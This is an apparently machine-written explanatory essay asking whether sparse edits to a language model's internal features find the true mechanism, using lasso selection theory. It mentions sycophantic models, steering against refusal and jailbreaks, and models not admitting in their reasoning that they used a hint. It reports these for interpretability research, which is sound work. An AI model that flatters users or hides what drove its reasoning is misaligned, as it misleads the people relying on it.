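# Do sparse internal edits find the right mechanism when features are correlated?

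## What a sparse edit is and what it would mean to find the right mechanism

A sparse edit changes a few of a language model's internal quantities while it runs, in order to alter what it writes. Researchers use such edits to make a model refuse dangerous requests, stop flattering its users or answer in another language, without changing its trained weights. The success of such a small edit is some evidence that it has found the part of the model responsible for the behaviour, but not proof. Statisticians face a similar question with the lasso, a regression method that picks a few variables out of many to explain an outcome. They know in some detail when it picks the true ones, and that correlation between variables can make it pick the wrong ones. The internal quantities of language models are often strongly correlated too, so the statistical results may help predict when a sparse edit will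 miss the right mechanism.

### Activations, features and three kinds of edit

A language model processes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, usually a few thousand numbers long. This vector is called the activation, written h. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", whose activation may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" at once. Such properties are called concepts.

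A single entry of the vector, or neuron, rarely matches a single concept and often responds to several unrelated ones. A common explanation is that models store more concepts than the vector has entries. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to decompose the activation h. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of values z, nearly all of them zero on any given token. The decoder multiplies each value z_j by a fixed direction d_j and adds up the results, which should come close to h. Each unit j is a feature, and it fires when z_j is above zero. After training, people usually infer what concept a feature stands for from the text on which it fires.

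Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activation, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If v points from English text towards French text, adding it can push the model towards answering in French. Ablation sets a feature to zero, which amounts to subtracting whatever the feature was contributing:

h′ = h − z_j d_j

A developer might ablate a feature that fires on praise for the user, hoping for blunter feedback. Clamping holds the feature at a chosen value c:

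h′ = h + (c − z_j) d_j

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) defines clamping as setting a feature to a chosen value c while every other feature keeps its value. Ablation is the case c = 0. Clamping a refusal feature at a high value should make the model decline more often.

Suppose a refusal feature has the value 6 on some prompt. Ablation subtracts 6d_j, and clamping at 10 adds 4d_j. On a prompt where the feature has the value 0, ablation changes nothing, while clamping adds 10d_j. Steering adds the same amount on both prompts. None of these formulas replaces h with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error stays in place and h changes only along d_j. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to several features at once. For each chosen feature, the edit subtracts the feature's value on the current prompt from its value on a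 donor prompt, multiplies the difference by the feature's direction, and adds the result to h.

An edit to features is itself a vector, with one entry for each feature. Its size is usually measured by L0, which counts the nonzero entries, or L1, which adds up their absolute values. An edit that lowers one feature by 6 and raises another by 4 has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 10. L0 is closer to what people mean by "few features", but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. L1 has a usable slope and tends to push small entries to exactly zero, so it is often used in place of L0. But L1 can miss differences in the number of features changed. Lowering each of two identical features by 2 has the same L1 as lowering one feature by 4, even though it changes twice as many features.

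The lasso uses L1 in the same way. Ordinary least-squares regression chooses a coefficient for each variable to minimize the squared prediction errors. The lasso adds a penalty proportional to the L1 size of the coefficients, which makes many of them zero. The variables with nonzero coefficients are the support.

### Why researchers want small edits

The hope behind a sparse edit is that changing a model in only a few places will disturb little else. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) defines the goal as editing as few sites as possible, subject to limits on how far the output may miss its target, how much unrelated behaviour may change and how strong the perturbation may be. The separate limit on unrelated behaviour is necessary because editing few sites did not prevent side effects in Zhang's multiple-choice experiments. Edits at eight sites or fewer shifted the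 model's next-token probabilities on a separate panel of 32 prompts by an average divergence of 0.11 to 0.58, against a tolerance of 0.001. The fitting procedure in those runs did not penalise side effects, so a better procedure might well reduce them.

Small edits are also easier to inspect. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, point out that a steering vector usually shifts thousands of neurons at once, leaving researchers to work out which ones matter. Their method typically switches on a task, such as naming a country's capital, by changing between 1 and 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in the attention heads (the components that carry information between token positions). They also warn that an edit that is sparse in features is dense in neurons, because the direction of a single SAE feature has many nonzero entries.

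The third attraction is the belief that a small edit that works has located the cause. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists many studies that checked a proposed location by editing there and seeing the behaviour change. It argues that a successful edit alone does not show that the location is necessary, or even that it is the best place to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether an edit's success shows that it targets the right part of a model. They studied an earlier method that makes a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because a simple classifier could detect truthfulness from them. With the original edit, the chosen heads clearly beat random sets of 16, which looks like successful localisation. Wang and Veitch then optimised the edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads now did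 about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 random heads individually. Five worked as well as the full set, although the classifier had rated none of the five highly.

A trained edit seems to have enough freedom to write truthfulness into a place that had nothing to do with it, and the same is true of any sparse edit optimised for effect. The experiment covers one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model, so we cannot estimate from it how often the inference from edit to location fails. It does show that the inference can fail even when the edit is tiny and works almost perfectly.

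### How features come to be correlated

Two features are correlated when the value of one helps predict the other. The most obvious cause is that their concepts occur together in text. Recipes mention ovens and temperatures, for example, and requests for help with a crime tend to mention weapons, victims and the police. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, includes adjustable correlations because concepts that co-occur in data tend to fire together in a network.

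The benchmark also contains hierarchies in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does, just as a golden retriever must be a dog and a dog must be an animal. This can make features that stand for different things highly correlated. For example, if a "dog" feature fires on 4% of tokens and a "golden retriever" feature fires on half of those and no others, the correlation between the two on/off signals is about 0.70.

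The autoencoder adds correlations of its own when it spreads one concept over several features. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate units for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" with no unit for punctuation marks in general. Under the definitions in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), such pieces rarely fire on the same inputs, whereas members of a "feature family" do. Splitting is therefore easy to miss, because a table of pairwise correlations would show nothing unusual between the comma and question-mark units, even though the two together could predict a general punctuation feature very well. Ablating only one would leave most of the concept intact. Near-duplicates, by contrast, point in similar directions and tend to fire together.

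The choice of prompts can also make features correlated. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data will separate them. Someone who studies refusal with harmful prompts about chemistry and harmless prompts about cooking has this problem, because a chemistry feature will track refusal nearly as well as a feature for harmful intent. If refusal does not depend on the chemistry feature, that feature is a proxy, which means it accompanies the mechanism on the prompts studied but is not part of it.

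### Three claims about an edit

Suppose a model tells users that their wrong answers are right, and a developer adds a steering direction that makes the praise disappear. The edit has changed the model's behaviour, at least on the prompts tried, but it may not act on the mechanism, meaning the internal variables and steps that led the model to agree with a wrong answer. The direction may only make the model curt, so that it drops the compliments but still endorses the mistake. The developer would also need separate evidence that the edit works on new inputs, such as long essays if the tests covered only arithmetic.

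Joshi and colleagues use refusal to separate these claims. If an activation predicts refusal, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activation changes refusal, we can say that intervening there has this effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that we have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to novel jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. They call a direction that steers the model a "control handle", which may mix several concepts and need not be a variable the model uses. In a pilot reading of 50 interpretability papers, they judged that the wording of roughly half of 186 claims could suggest more than the method had established.

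The gap can be wide on new inputs. When Zhang kept the selected sites but refitted the edit's strengths on held-out multiple-choice questions, recovery of the target answers was about 0.99, where 1 is full recovery. With the whole edit frozen, as it would be in deployment, recovery was about 0.02. The refitting used the target outputs for the new questions, so the higher figure shows only that edits at those sites can produce the right answers when the strengths are fitted to those answers. After Wang and Veitch's experiment, we should expect the same of many sites.

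Steering also has uneven effects in a case closer to safety. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports attempts to steer models to admit, in their written reasoning, that they relied on a hint in the prompt. On the largest model tested, steering raised the admission rate by 0.26 on one benchmark, but by only 0.10 and 0.07 on two others. The rate barely changed for the smaller models.

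Editing the right mechanism does not guarantee that the edit will work on new inputs either. Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally validated mechanism may not give reliable control, partly because other components can compensate when one is disabled. An edit can also work on new harmful requests without changing whatever the model uses to recognise harm. For example, it could force a refusal on every prompt, though this would make the model useless.

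### What could count as the true support

Sparse regression assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the variables plus noise, and that most of the true weights are zero. The variables with nonzero weights form the true support, and a selection method succeeds if it returns that set. A sparse edit has no equivalent true set, because many different edits may produce the output change the experimenter wants, and nothing in the problem identifies one of them as correct. We therefore have to define what makes features right before we can ask whether an edit has found them.

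One way to know the true mechanism is to build it into the model. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers (the usual architecture of language models) whose circuits, the parts that carry out the task and the connections between them, are known by design. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes how a compiler turns a short program into a transformer and researchers then train a more realistic network to match its circuit, penalising contributions from components outside it. Because the designers chose the true support, researchers can count hits and misses as in a regression simulation. However, success on small, purpose-built networks may not carry over to a large model that learned its behaviour from text. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) therefore examines pretrained models with published circuits alongside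 semi-synthetic ones. It also tests the reference circuits themselves, which may not perform best.

For an ordinary model, one can define the true support as the variables that carry the causal effect from input to output. The idea comes from mediation analysis. In an example from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a drug affects patients directly and also leads them to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Aspirin is the mediator, and the effect that passes through it is the indirect effect. The paper treats neurons as mediators between a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and the model's continuation.

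To measure an indirect effect, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) sets out, one runs the model normally, runs it again on the same input with the mediator set to another value, and compares the outputs. In symbols, with m for the measured output, x for the input, z₁ for the mediator's natural value and z₂ for the alternative:

indirect effect = m(x, z₂) − m(x, z₁)

If z₂ is the value that the component takes when the prompt says "man" instead of "nurse", the difference is the part of the prompt's effect that passes through that component. The ideal is a set of neurons that, in the words of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), "completely mediate" the effect of the input change on the output. But two pathways may each be able to carry the effect, so more than one set could count as the true one. Which set qualifies also depends on the choice of z₂ and the prompts.

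The remaining option is to look for variables whose effect stays the same across kinds of input. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, work with data from several environments, such as normal cells and cells in which a gene has been knocked out. They look for a set S of variables with

Y = μ + X_S γ + ε

where Y is the outcome, X_S the variables in the set, and the constant μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment. The noise must also be independent of X_S. The direct causes of Y pass this test as long as no environment interferes with Y itself. Variables that merely accompany the causes will often fail it; *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) calls them spurious. Grass helps a classifier recognise cows until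 it meets a cow on a beach.

For a language model, the environments might be chat, code and translated text, and the true support would be the features whose effect on refusal is the same in all of them. The method relies heavily on the environments being different. Peters and colleagues show that if the environments are all alike and the variables follow a joint normal distribution, every subset of variables passes the test. Even when the environments differ, several sets may pass, and the method then returns only the variables that all of them share.

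A feature can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a chemistry feature might carry the whole effect on refusal in chat and none of it in code. It belongs to the true support if we want to know what mediates refusal in chat, but not if its effect must be the same everywhere. Someone tracing a single failure probably wants the mediators for that kind of prompt. A safety fix that must work on inputs nobody has collected yet needs something closer to invariance. Planted mechanisms are mainly useful for testing whether a selection method can be trusted at all.

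## When the lasso selects the true variables and when it selects a proxy

A regression simulation is the simplest kind of planted mechanism, because the statistician chooses which variables affect the outcome and can then check whether the lasso selects exactly those variables. The result depends mainly on how the irrelevant variables correlate with the true ones. For some correlations, the lasso selects a proxy no matter how much data is available.

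### The lasso and its optimality conditions

In symbols, the sparse regression model is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_p x_p + noise

where p is the number of candidate variables. To keep things simple, let every variable have mean 0 and variance 1, so that the covariance of two variables is just their correlation. The lasso chooses coefficients b₁, …, b_p that minimise

½ E(y − b₁x₁ − … − b_p x_p)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |b_p|)

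Here E is the average over the data, and λ sets how strongly the lasso penalizes large coefficients. At λ = 0 the lasso is ordinary least squares. As λ rises, it sets more coefficients to zero, and eventually all of them. The ½ only simplifies the algebra, but some papers leave it out, so their values of λ are on a different scale.

Call the unexplained part of the outcome the residual, r = y − b₁x₁ − … − b_p x_p. Raising b_j by a tiny amount δ lowers the error term by about δ·E(x_j r). If b_j is already positive, it also raises the penalty by λδ. At the minimum the two effects must cancel, which gives the optimality conditions:

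E(x_j r) = λ if b_j is positive, and −λ if b_j is negative

|E(x_j r)| ≤ λ if b_j is zero

Every variable the lasso selects therefore keeps a covariance of size λ with the residual, so the selected variables don't explain as much of the outcome as they could. For example, if there is a single variable and its true coefficient is 1, the lasso estimates 1 − λ. This effect, called shrinkage, causes most of the problems in this section, because the lasso excludes an irrelevant variable only if that variable has little covariance with the part of the outcome that shrinkage leaves unexplained.

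### The irrepresentable condition

When there is no noise, we can use the optimality conditions to check whether the lasso can select exactly the true variables, with the right signs.

Let S be the true support, C_SS the matrix of correlations among the true variables, and s the list of signs (+1 or −1) of their true coefficients. The residual now contains only the shrinkage, that is, the gap β_S − b_S between the true and fitted coefficients, multiplied by the true variables. Applying the first optimality condition to all the true variables at once gives

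C_SS(β_S − b_S) = λs, and so β_S − b_S = λ C_SS⁻¹ s

Now take an irrelevant variable x_j and let c_j be the row of its correlations with the true variables. Its covariance with the residual is c_j(β_S − b_S), which equals λ c_j C_SS⁻¹ s. The second optimality condition says that this can be at most λ in size. Dividing both sides by λ leaves

|c_j C_SS⁻¹ s| ≤ 1

This is the irrepresentable condition, and it must hold for every irrelevant variable. The row c_j C_SS⁻¹ contains the coefficients from regressing x_j on the true variables. Multiplying by s sums those coefficients, with a plus sign for each true variable that raises the outcome and a minus sign for each that lowers it. An irrelevant variable violates the condition when the true variables predict it strongly, with coefficients that have the same signs as their effects on the outcome.

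The penalty λ cancels out of the formula, so tuning λ cannot repair a violation. The formula also does not include the number of observations, so more data of the same kind will not help. It depends on the signs of the true coefficients but not on their sizes.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named the condition and proved that it is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right variables. They first held the number of variables fixed and let the number of observations grow. If the left-hand side stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the probability that the lasso finds the right variables with the right signs approaches 1, given a suitable λ. That probability can approach 1 only if the left-hand side is below 1, even when someone who knows the right variables and signs picks the best λ for each dataset. The two results leave only borderline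 cases unresolved, where the left-hand side approaches 1 from below as the data grow. When the number of variables also grows, they proved that the condition is sufficient but found it hard to establish that it is necessary.

They also checked how sharp the boundary is in practice. They generated 100 sets of 32 variables, with five of them true in each set, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each set, counting a run as a success if any λ gave the right answer. The lasso nearly always succeeded when the condition's value was below about 0.8 and almost never did when it was above about 1.3.

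### Three variables, one of them a proxy

The smallest example has two true variables and one proxy. Let

y = x₁ + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. A third variable x₃ has no effect on y, but its correlation with each of the other two is 0.6. We can build it as x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + e, where e is unrelated noise with variance 0.28. There is no noise in y, and we have unlimited data.

Regressing x₃ on the true variables gives each a coefficient of 0.6. Both true variables raise the outcome, so the condition's value is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, above the limit of 1.

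To see what the lasso does instead, start with a very high λ and lower it. While all the coefficients are zero, the residual is y itself. Its covariance is 1 with x₁, 1 with x₂ and 1.2 with x₃. The proxy therefore enters first, as soon as λ falls below 1.2, with a coefficient of 1.2 − λ. The covariance of x₁ with the residual is then

1 − 0.6(1.2 − λ) = 0.28 + 0.6λ

which is smaller than λ until λ has fallen to 0.7. The same goes for x₂. So for every λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso selects x₃ and neither of the true variables.

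Below 0.7 all three variables are in. Solving the optimality conditions gives

b₁ = b₂ = 1 − 1.43λ and b₃ = 0.71λ

The proxy's coefficient shrinks along with λ but reaches zero only when λ does, at which point we are no longer using the lasso.

The L1 penalty causes the lasso to select the proxy. One unit of x₃ can replace 0.6 units of x₁ and 0.6 units of x₂, which cuts the L1 norm from 1.2 to 1 and so reduces the penalty by 0.2λ. Using x₃ also adds the unrelated noise e to the prediction, which raises the loss by 0.14b₃². The two effects balance at the margin when 0.28b₃ = 0.2λ, which gives the coefficient of 0.71λ. Zhao and Yu explain more generally that the lasso shrinks the true coefficients too much and then selects correlated irrelevant variables to compensate.

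Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, work out the example for any number of true variables. If s₀ true variables are uncorrelated and have positive effects, and the proxy has correlation a with each, the condition fails when a exceeds 1/s₀. The lasso then has at most an even chance of finding the right variables and signs, at any sample size and any λ. With ten true variables, a correlation slightly above 0.1 with each is enough for the condition to fail.

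Changing the sign of one coefficient can change which variables the lasso selects. Suppose y = x₁ − x₂ and the three variables are unchanged. The condition's value is now 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, because x₃ increases with both true variables, while y increases with x₁ and decreases with x₂. The lasso selects only x₁ and x₂ for every λ between 0 and 1. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar pair of cases with 1,000 observations and a proxy built from two-thirds of each true variable. The lasso selected the proxy first and never dropped it when the true coefficients were 2 and 3, but it selected the right variables at a suitable λ when they were −2 and 3.

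Extra correlation can also help the lasso. Suppose x₁ and x₂ also had a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Regressing x₃ on them would then give coefficients of 0.375 each, because x₁ and x₂ would carry overlapping information. The condition's value would be 0.75, so the lasso would succeed on y = x₁ + x₂.

### Why a table of correlations is not enough

We therefore cannot judge the risk by looking for large pairwise correlations. With the same correlation of 0.6, the lasso failed in one case above but not in two others. Small correlations can also cause failure, since many of them can add up. *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026) gives a realistic case, with 102 company characteristics and 5,151 correlations between them. Ninety percent of these correlations lie between −0.16 and 0.19, and the paper notes that such figures do not verify the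 condition. For example, if a proxy had a correlation of 0.19 with each of six uncorrelated true variables, all with positive effects, its value would be 1.14.

Zhao and Yu give a simple test that guarantees success. The condition holds if every correlation is smaller in absolute value than 1/(2q − 1) by a fixed proportion, where q is the number of true variables. The limit is 0.33 for two true variables but 0.026 for 20, which few real datasets would meet. They also drew random correlation matrices to see how often the condition holds without this limit. With 64 variables, it held for 69% of the matrices when eight variables were true and for 4% when 16 were. With 256 variables, 64 of them true, it never held in 1,000 draws.

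Correlations between real features have more structure than random matrices do, and some structures satisfy the condition. For example, it holds for any number of true variables if the variables form a sequence in which correlation decays geometrically with distance. It also holds if the variables fall into unrelated blocks and the condition holds within each block. But it may not hold for a large set of correlated features, and checking it directly requires already knowing the true variables.

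### Good predictions from the wrong variables

In the example, the best single predictor of y is x₃, which explains 72% of the variance, while x₁ and x₂ explain 50% each. The best pair is x₁ and x₂, the true variables, which together explain all of it. So the best single variable is not part of the best pair, and a researcher who wanted the smallest model that predicts reasonably well could easily stop at the proxy, x₃.

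Selecting a proxy can make predictions much worse when the correlation changes. Suppose the researcher selects x₃ and refits its coefficient by ordinary least squares, which gives the prediction 1.2x₃. The mean squared error is 0.56, against 2 for predicting zero every time. Then suppose that on new inputs x₃ is unrelated to x₁ and x₂, although y is still x₁ + x₂. The error rises to 2 + 1.2² = 3.44, which is worse than predicting zero, because the prediction now varies in a way unrelated to y.

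Without refitting, the damage depends on λ:

| λ | Coefficients of x₁ and x₂ | Coefficient of x₃ | Error on the original data | Error once x₃ is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1 the lasso explains about 99% of the variance and still includes the proxy. This mistake would be hard to detect from the lasso's predictions, even after the shift, because the proxy's coefficient is too small to add much prediction error. It still counts as a selection error because the coefficient is not zero.

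The same separation holds much more generally. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) uses the compatibility condition for accurate coefficients and the irrepresentable condition for correct selection. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, studied the case where the irrepresentable condition fails. No choice of λ then gives reliable selection, but under weaker assumptions the coefficients still converge to the true ones. With high probability, the lasso selects all the true variables whose effects are large enough, along with some false ones that have small coefficients.

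This suggests discarding the small coefficients. Javanmard and Montanari study a version that runs the lasso, refits the selected variables by least squares, and keeps only the largest coefficients. In the three-variable example, this selects exactly the true variables for any λ below 0.7, because refitting all three variables gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 0. For λ between 0.7 and 1.2 it fails, because the lasso has already dropped both true variables. The researcher must also know how many variables to keep.

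They tried the method on a dataset of crime rates in 1,994 American communities, with 106 other attributes as candidate variables. They treated the 13 attributes with the largest coefficients in the full data as the true variables, then ran the lasso on 85 randomly chosen communities. At one setting of λ, it selected four of the 13 true variables and four false ones. At a lower setting, it selected ten true variables and eight false ones. After refitting, there was a visible gap between the large coefficients, which mostly belonged to true variables, and the small ones, which mostly belonged to false variables.

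### Different data can repair the condition

More data from the same source would leave the correlation of 0.6 where it is, but data from a different source could break it. Suppose a fraction f of the inputs come from a setting where x₃ varies independently of x₁ and x₂, with the same variance as before. In the pooled data its correlation with each true variable is 0.6(1 − f), and the condition's value becomes

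1.2(1 − f)

This is below 1 when f is more than 1/6. At f = 1/6, x₃ also stops being the best single variable, because its correlation of 0.5 with each true variable gives it an R² of 0.50, the same as theirs.

Even with unlimited data, at least a sixth of the inputs must come from the second setting. Just above a sixth, the margin is so small that a finite sample could easily make the lasso select the proxy again. If half of the inputs come from the second setting, the value drops to 0.6, which leaves a much larger margin. In a study of refusal, these inputs might be harmless questions about chemistry and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry.

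It is hard to know which variables to separate. Someone who suspects the chemistry feature can easily collect harmless chemistry questions, but there may be hundreds of other proxies that nobody has thought of. A broad mix of inputs could break many of these correlations without anyone identifying them first, though it isn't guaranteed to break any particular one.

### How much data, and how large an effect

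So far there has been no noise. With noise and limited data, the lasso needs two more things even when the irrepresentable condition holds.

The penalty λ must be large enough to keep out variables that match the noise by accident, as at least a few will when there are thousands of candidates. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of observations, the largest accidental covariance is on the order of σ√(log p / n), so λ must be at least that large. But λ also shrinks the true coefficients, the j-th by λ times the j-th entry of C_SS⁻¹ s, as derived above. If a true coefficient is smaller than this shrinkage, the lasso sets it to zero or gets its sign wrong, so it cannot correctly recover small true effects, whatever the correlations are.

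Zhao and Yu required the smallest true coefficient to stay well above the noise level. According to Javanmard and Montanari, Wainwright later reduced this minimum to a constant times σ√(log p / n), and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. So a mechanism with two strong components and twenty faint ones may appear to have only two.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many observations the lasso needs. For independent, normally distributed variables, s of them true, the threshold is

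n = 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

with the natural logarithm. As the problem grows, the probability of finding the exact support approaches 1 when n is above the threshold by a fixed proportion, provided that λ is suitable and the true coefficients are large enough. When n is below it by a fixed proportion, the probability approaches 0 for any λ.

The number of observations the lasso needs depends much more on the number of true variables than on the number of candidates. With 16,384 candidates and 20 true variables, the threshold is about 409 observations. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 28, but increasing the number of true variables to 200 instead raises the threshold to about 4,080.

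Correlation makes the guarantee more expensive. Let ε be the margin by which the condition holds, counting every regression coefficient as positive to allow for the worst combination of signs. Wainwright then multiplies the leading term, 2s log(p − s), by

C_max / (ε² C_min)

where C_max is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix and C_min a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the true variables' own matrix. These measure how close the variables are to being redundant. Halving the margin quadruples the factor, so a set of variables that only just meets the condition may need an impractical amount of data. This is the amount that guarantees success, and the lasso may manage with less.

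These figures are only rough guides for a language model's features, because the features are zero on most tokens, and so far from normally distributed, and tokens from the same document are not independent observations. *Price of Quality* (2026) extends the theory to data in which some observations are noisier than others and derives a similar threshold, but only for independent variables.

Another limit of these theorems is that they establish only when the lasso recovers the nonzero coefficients of a regression equation, not whether the selected variables are causes. *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery* (2025), which looks for the terms of physical equations, states the recovery theorem and notes that it is not a result about causal relevance. The paper decides which terms matter by deleting them and measuring the effect.

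### False discoveries among independent variables

*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that even when the variables are independent, the lasso can select irrelevant variables before it has selected all the true ones. The lasso path is the sequence of solutions as λ falls from a high value towards zero, with variables entering and sometimes leaving along the way.

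The main simulation had 1,000 independent variables and 1,010 observations. The first 200 variables had a true coefficient of 4 and the rest had a coefficient of zero, with noise of variance 1. The effects were so strong that ordinary least squares would rank all 200 true variables at the top almost every time. Over 100 runs of the lasso, the first false variable entered after an average of only 32 true ones. By the time all 200 true variables had entered, about 15% of the selected variables were false.

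Shrinkage is again responsible, because it leaves part of each selected true variable's effect in the residual. These leftover effects are negligible with a handful of true variables, but with 200 they add up to something like extra noise. In any finite sample, even independent variables are slightly correlated by chance, so some irrelevant variables will match this noise closely enough to enter the model. This is the same proxy problem, except that the chance correlations would disappear with enough data.

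Su and colleagues also analyzed the case where the true variables make up a fixed share of all the candidates and the number of observations grows in proportion to the number of candidates. They proved that no λ, even one chosen after looking at the data, then gives both few false discoveries and few missed variables. This holds however strong the effects are, and even without noise.

This is consistent with Wainwright's result. By his formula, 200 true variables among 1,000 would need about 2,870 observations, nearly three times as many as the simulation had, so errors were to be expected. The newer result adds how many errors there will be and how early they enter. A second simulation was closer to Wainwright's threshold, with 18 true variables among 1,000 and 250 observations, where the formula gives about 267. When the last true variable entered, an average of 13% of the selected variables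 were false. Without noise, that average fell to 1.7%, and the lasso recovered the exact support in three runs out of four.

How reliably the lasso selects the true features in a language model depends largely on how many features the behaviour involves. If it involves five out of many thousands, a few hundred observations might be enough to avoid errors from accidental correlations. If it involves several hundred, the first 20 features to enter may well include false ones, and the order of entry is a poor guide to importance.

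The lasso is also more likely to select a proxy when there are very few observations. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, simulated 50 observations of 1,000 and then 10,000 independent variables. They found that a couple of unrelated variables can approximate almost any variable well enough to replace it. An interpretability study with 50 prompts and thousands of features has much the same problem.

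### Counting variables instead of adding up their sizes

Since shrinkage causes so much of the trouble, one might charge for the number of variables and leave their coefficients alone. This is L0 selection, which minimises

½ E(y − b₁x₁ − … − b_p x_p)² + μ × (number of nonzero coefficients)

where μ is the price of each variable. In the three-variable example, the true pair has no error and costs 2μ. The proxy alone costs 0.28 + μ, and selecting nothing costs 1. So L0 selects exactly the true pair whenever μ is between 0 and 0.28, whereas the lasso does not select it at any λ above zero. Once x₁ and x₂ are in with their full coefficients, nothing is left in the residual for x₃ to explain.

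The advantage extends beyond this example. Zhao and Yu note that traditional methods that compare all subsets of variables, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), find the true model given enough data, whether or not the irrepresentable condition holds. Su and colleagues prove that in their setting, where the lasso inevitably makes errors, a suitable L0 penalty separates true variables from false ones almost perfectly if the effects are strong enough.

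But L0 can select the proxy too. If μ is between 0.28 and 0.72, x₃ alone minimises the objective. L0 also selects x₃ if the researcher allows only one variable, or asks for the smallest set that explains at least 70% of the variance. In each case, the proxy is the correct answer to the problem as posed. This is worrying for sparse edits, because researchers often look for the smallest edit that changes the output by a required amount. If the requirement is loose, a single feature that summarises several true ones may meet it, and an exhaustive search would then return that feature instead of the mechanism.

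The other drawback is computation. There are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 20 features from 16,384, so trying them all is infeasible. Better methods can rule out many sets without trying them, but Wainwright points out that L0 problems are NP-hard in general, which makes it very unlikely that a fast method exists for all of them. That result allows the variables to have any correlations, so it doesn't imply that searching among correlated features is easy. But it concerns the worst case, and a particular set of correlated features may be manageable. Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard (2021) mention recent progress on practical L0 methods in *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design*.

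Even unlimited computing power would not remove the effect of correlation when the data are noisy. Kumar and colleagues quote a theorem on how many observations an exhaustive search needs if it knows the number of true variables, k. It measures the difficulty of the problem by

α = β_min² ρ / σ²

where β_min is the smallest true coefficient, σ² is the variance of the noise, and ρ measures how much of the true variables remains unexplained by the best competing set of the same size. A smaller α means a harder problem. In the three-variable example, the strongest competitor is x₃ together with one of the true variables. That pair predicts 56% of the variance of the missing true variable, so ρ is 0.44, whereas it would be 1 if the proxy were uncorrelated with both. When correlation is the bottleneck, the number of observations that guarantees success grows in proportion to 1/ρ, or about 2.3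 times in this case.

SCAD and MCP, two of the best-known penalties between L1 and L0, shrink small coefficients but leave large ones nearly untouched. Kumar and colleagues compared them with the lasso and the elastic net, a relative of the lasso that tends to give correlated variables similar coefficients. They ran more than 28 million fits on problems with 500 variables and 80 patterns of correlation. SCAD, MCP and a method that runs the lasso on many resamples of the data made the fewest false discoveries. The elastic net made the most, with the lasso in between. These differences depended only weakly on α. But as α fell, every method reached a point beyond which it missed more and more of the true variables, especially when there were many to find.

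In the extreme case, two sets of variables predict the outcome equally well on every input. Meinshausen and Yu observe that if the sets are also the same size, there is no hope of telling which is the true one. The simplest example is two features that always fire together with the same strength. The L0 and L1 penalties are the same whichever feature is selected. To choose between the features, a researcher would need inputs on which they differ or a way to change one while holding the other fixed.

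## Obtaining candidate features: what correlation does to sparse autoencoders

The lasso starts from a fixed list of variables, and the theorems about it assume that the true ones are on the list. Someone editing a language model has no such list and usually trains an SAE to produce one. That training also rewards sparsity, so correlation can distort the candidate features before anyone chooses among them.

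### The training loss

In symbols, an SAE with m features rebuilds an activation h as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

where b is a constant vector that the SAE also learns. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

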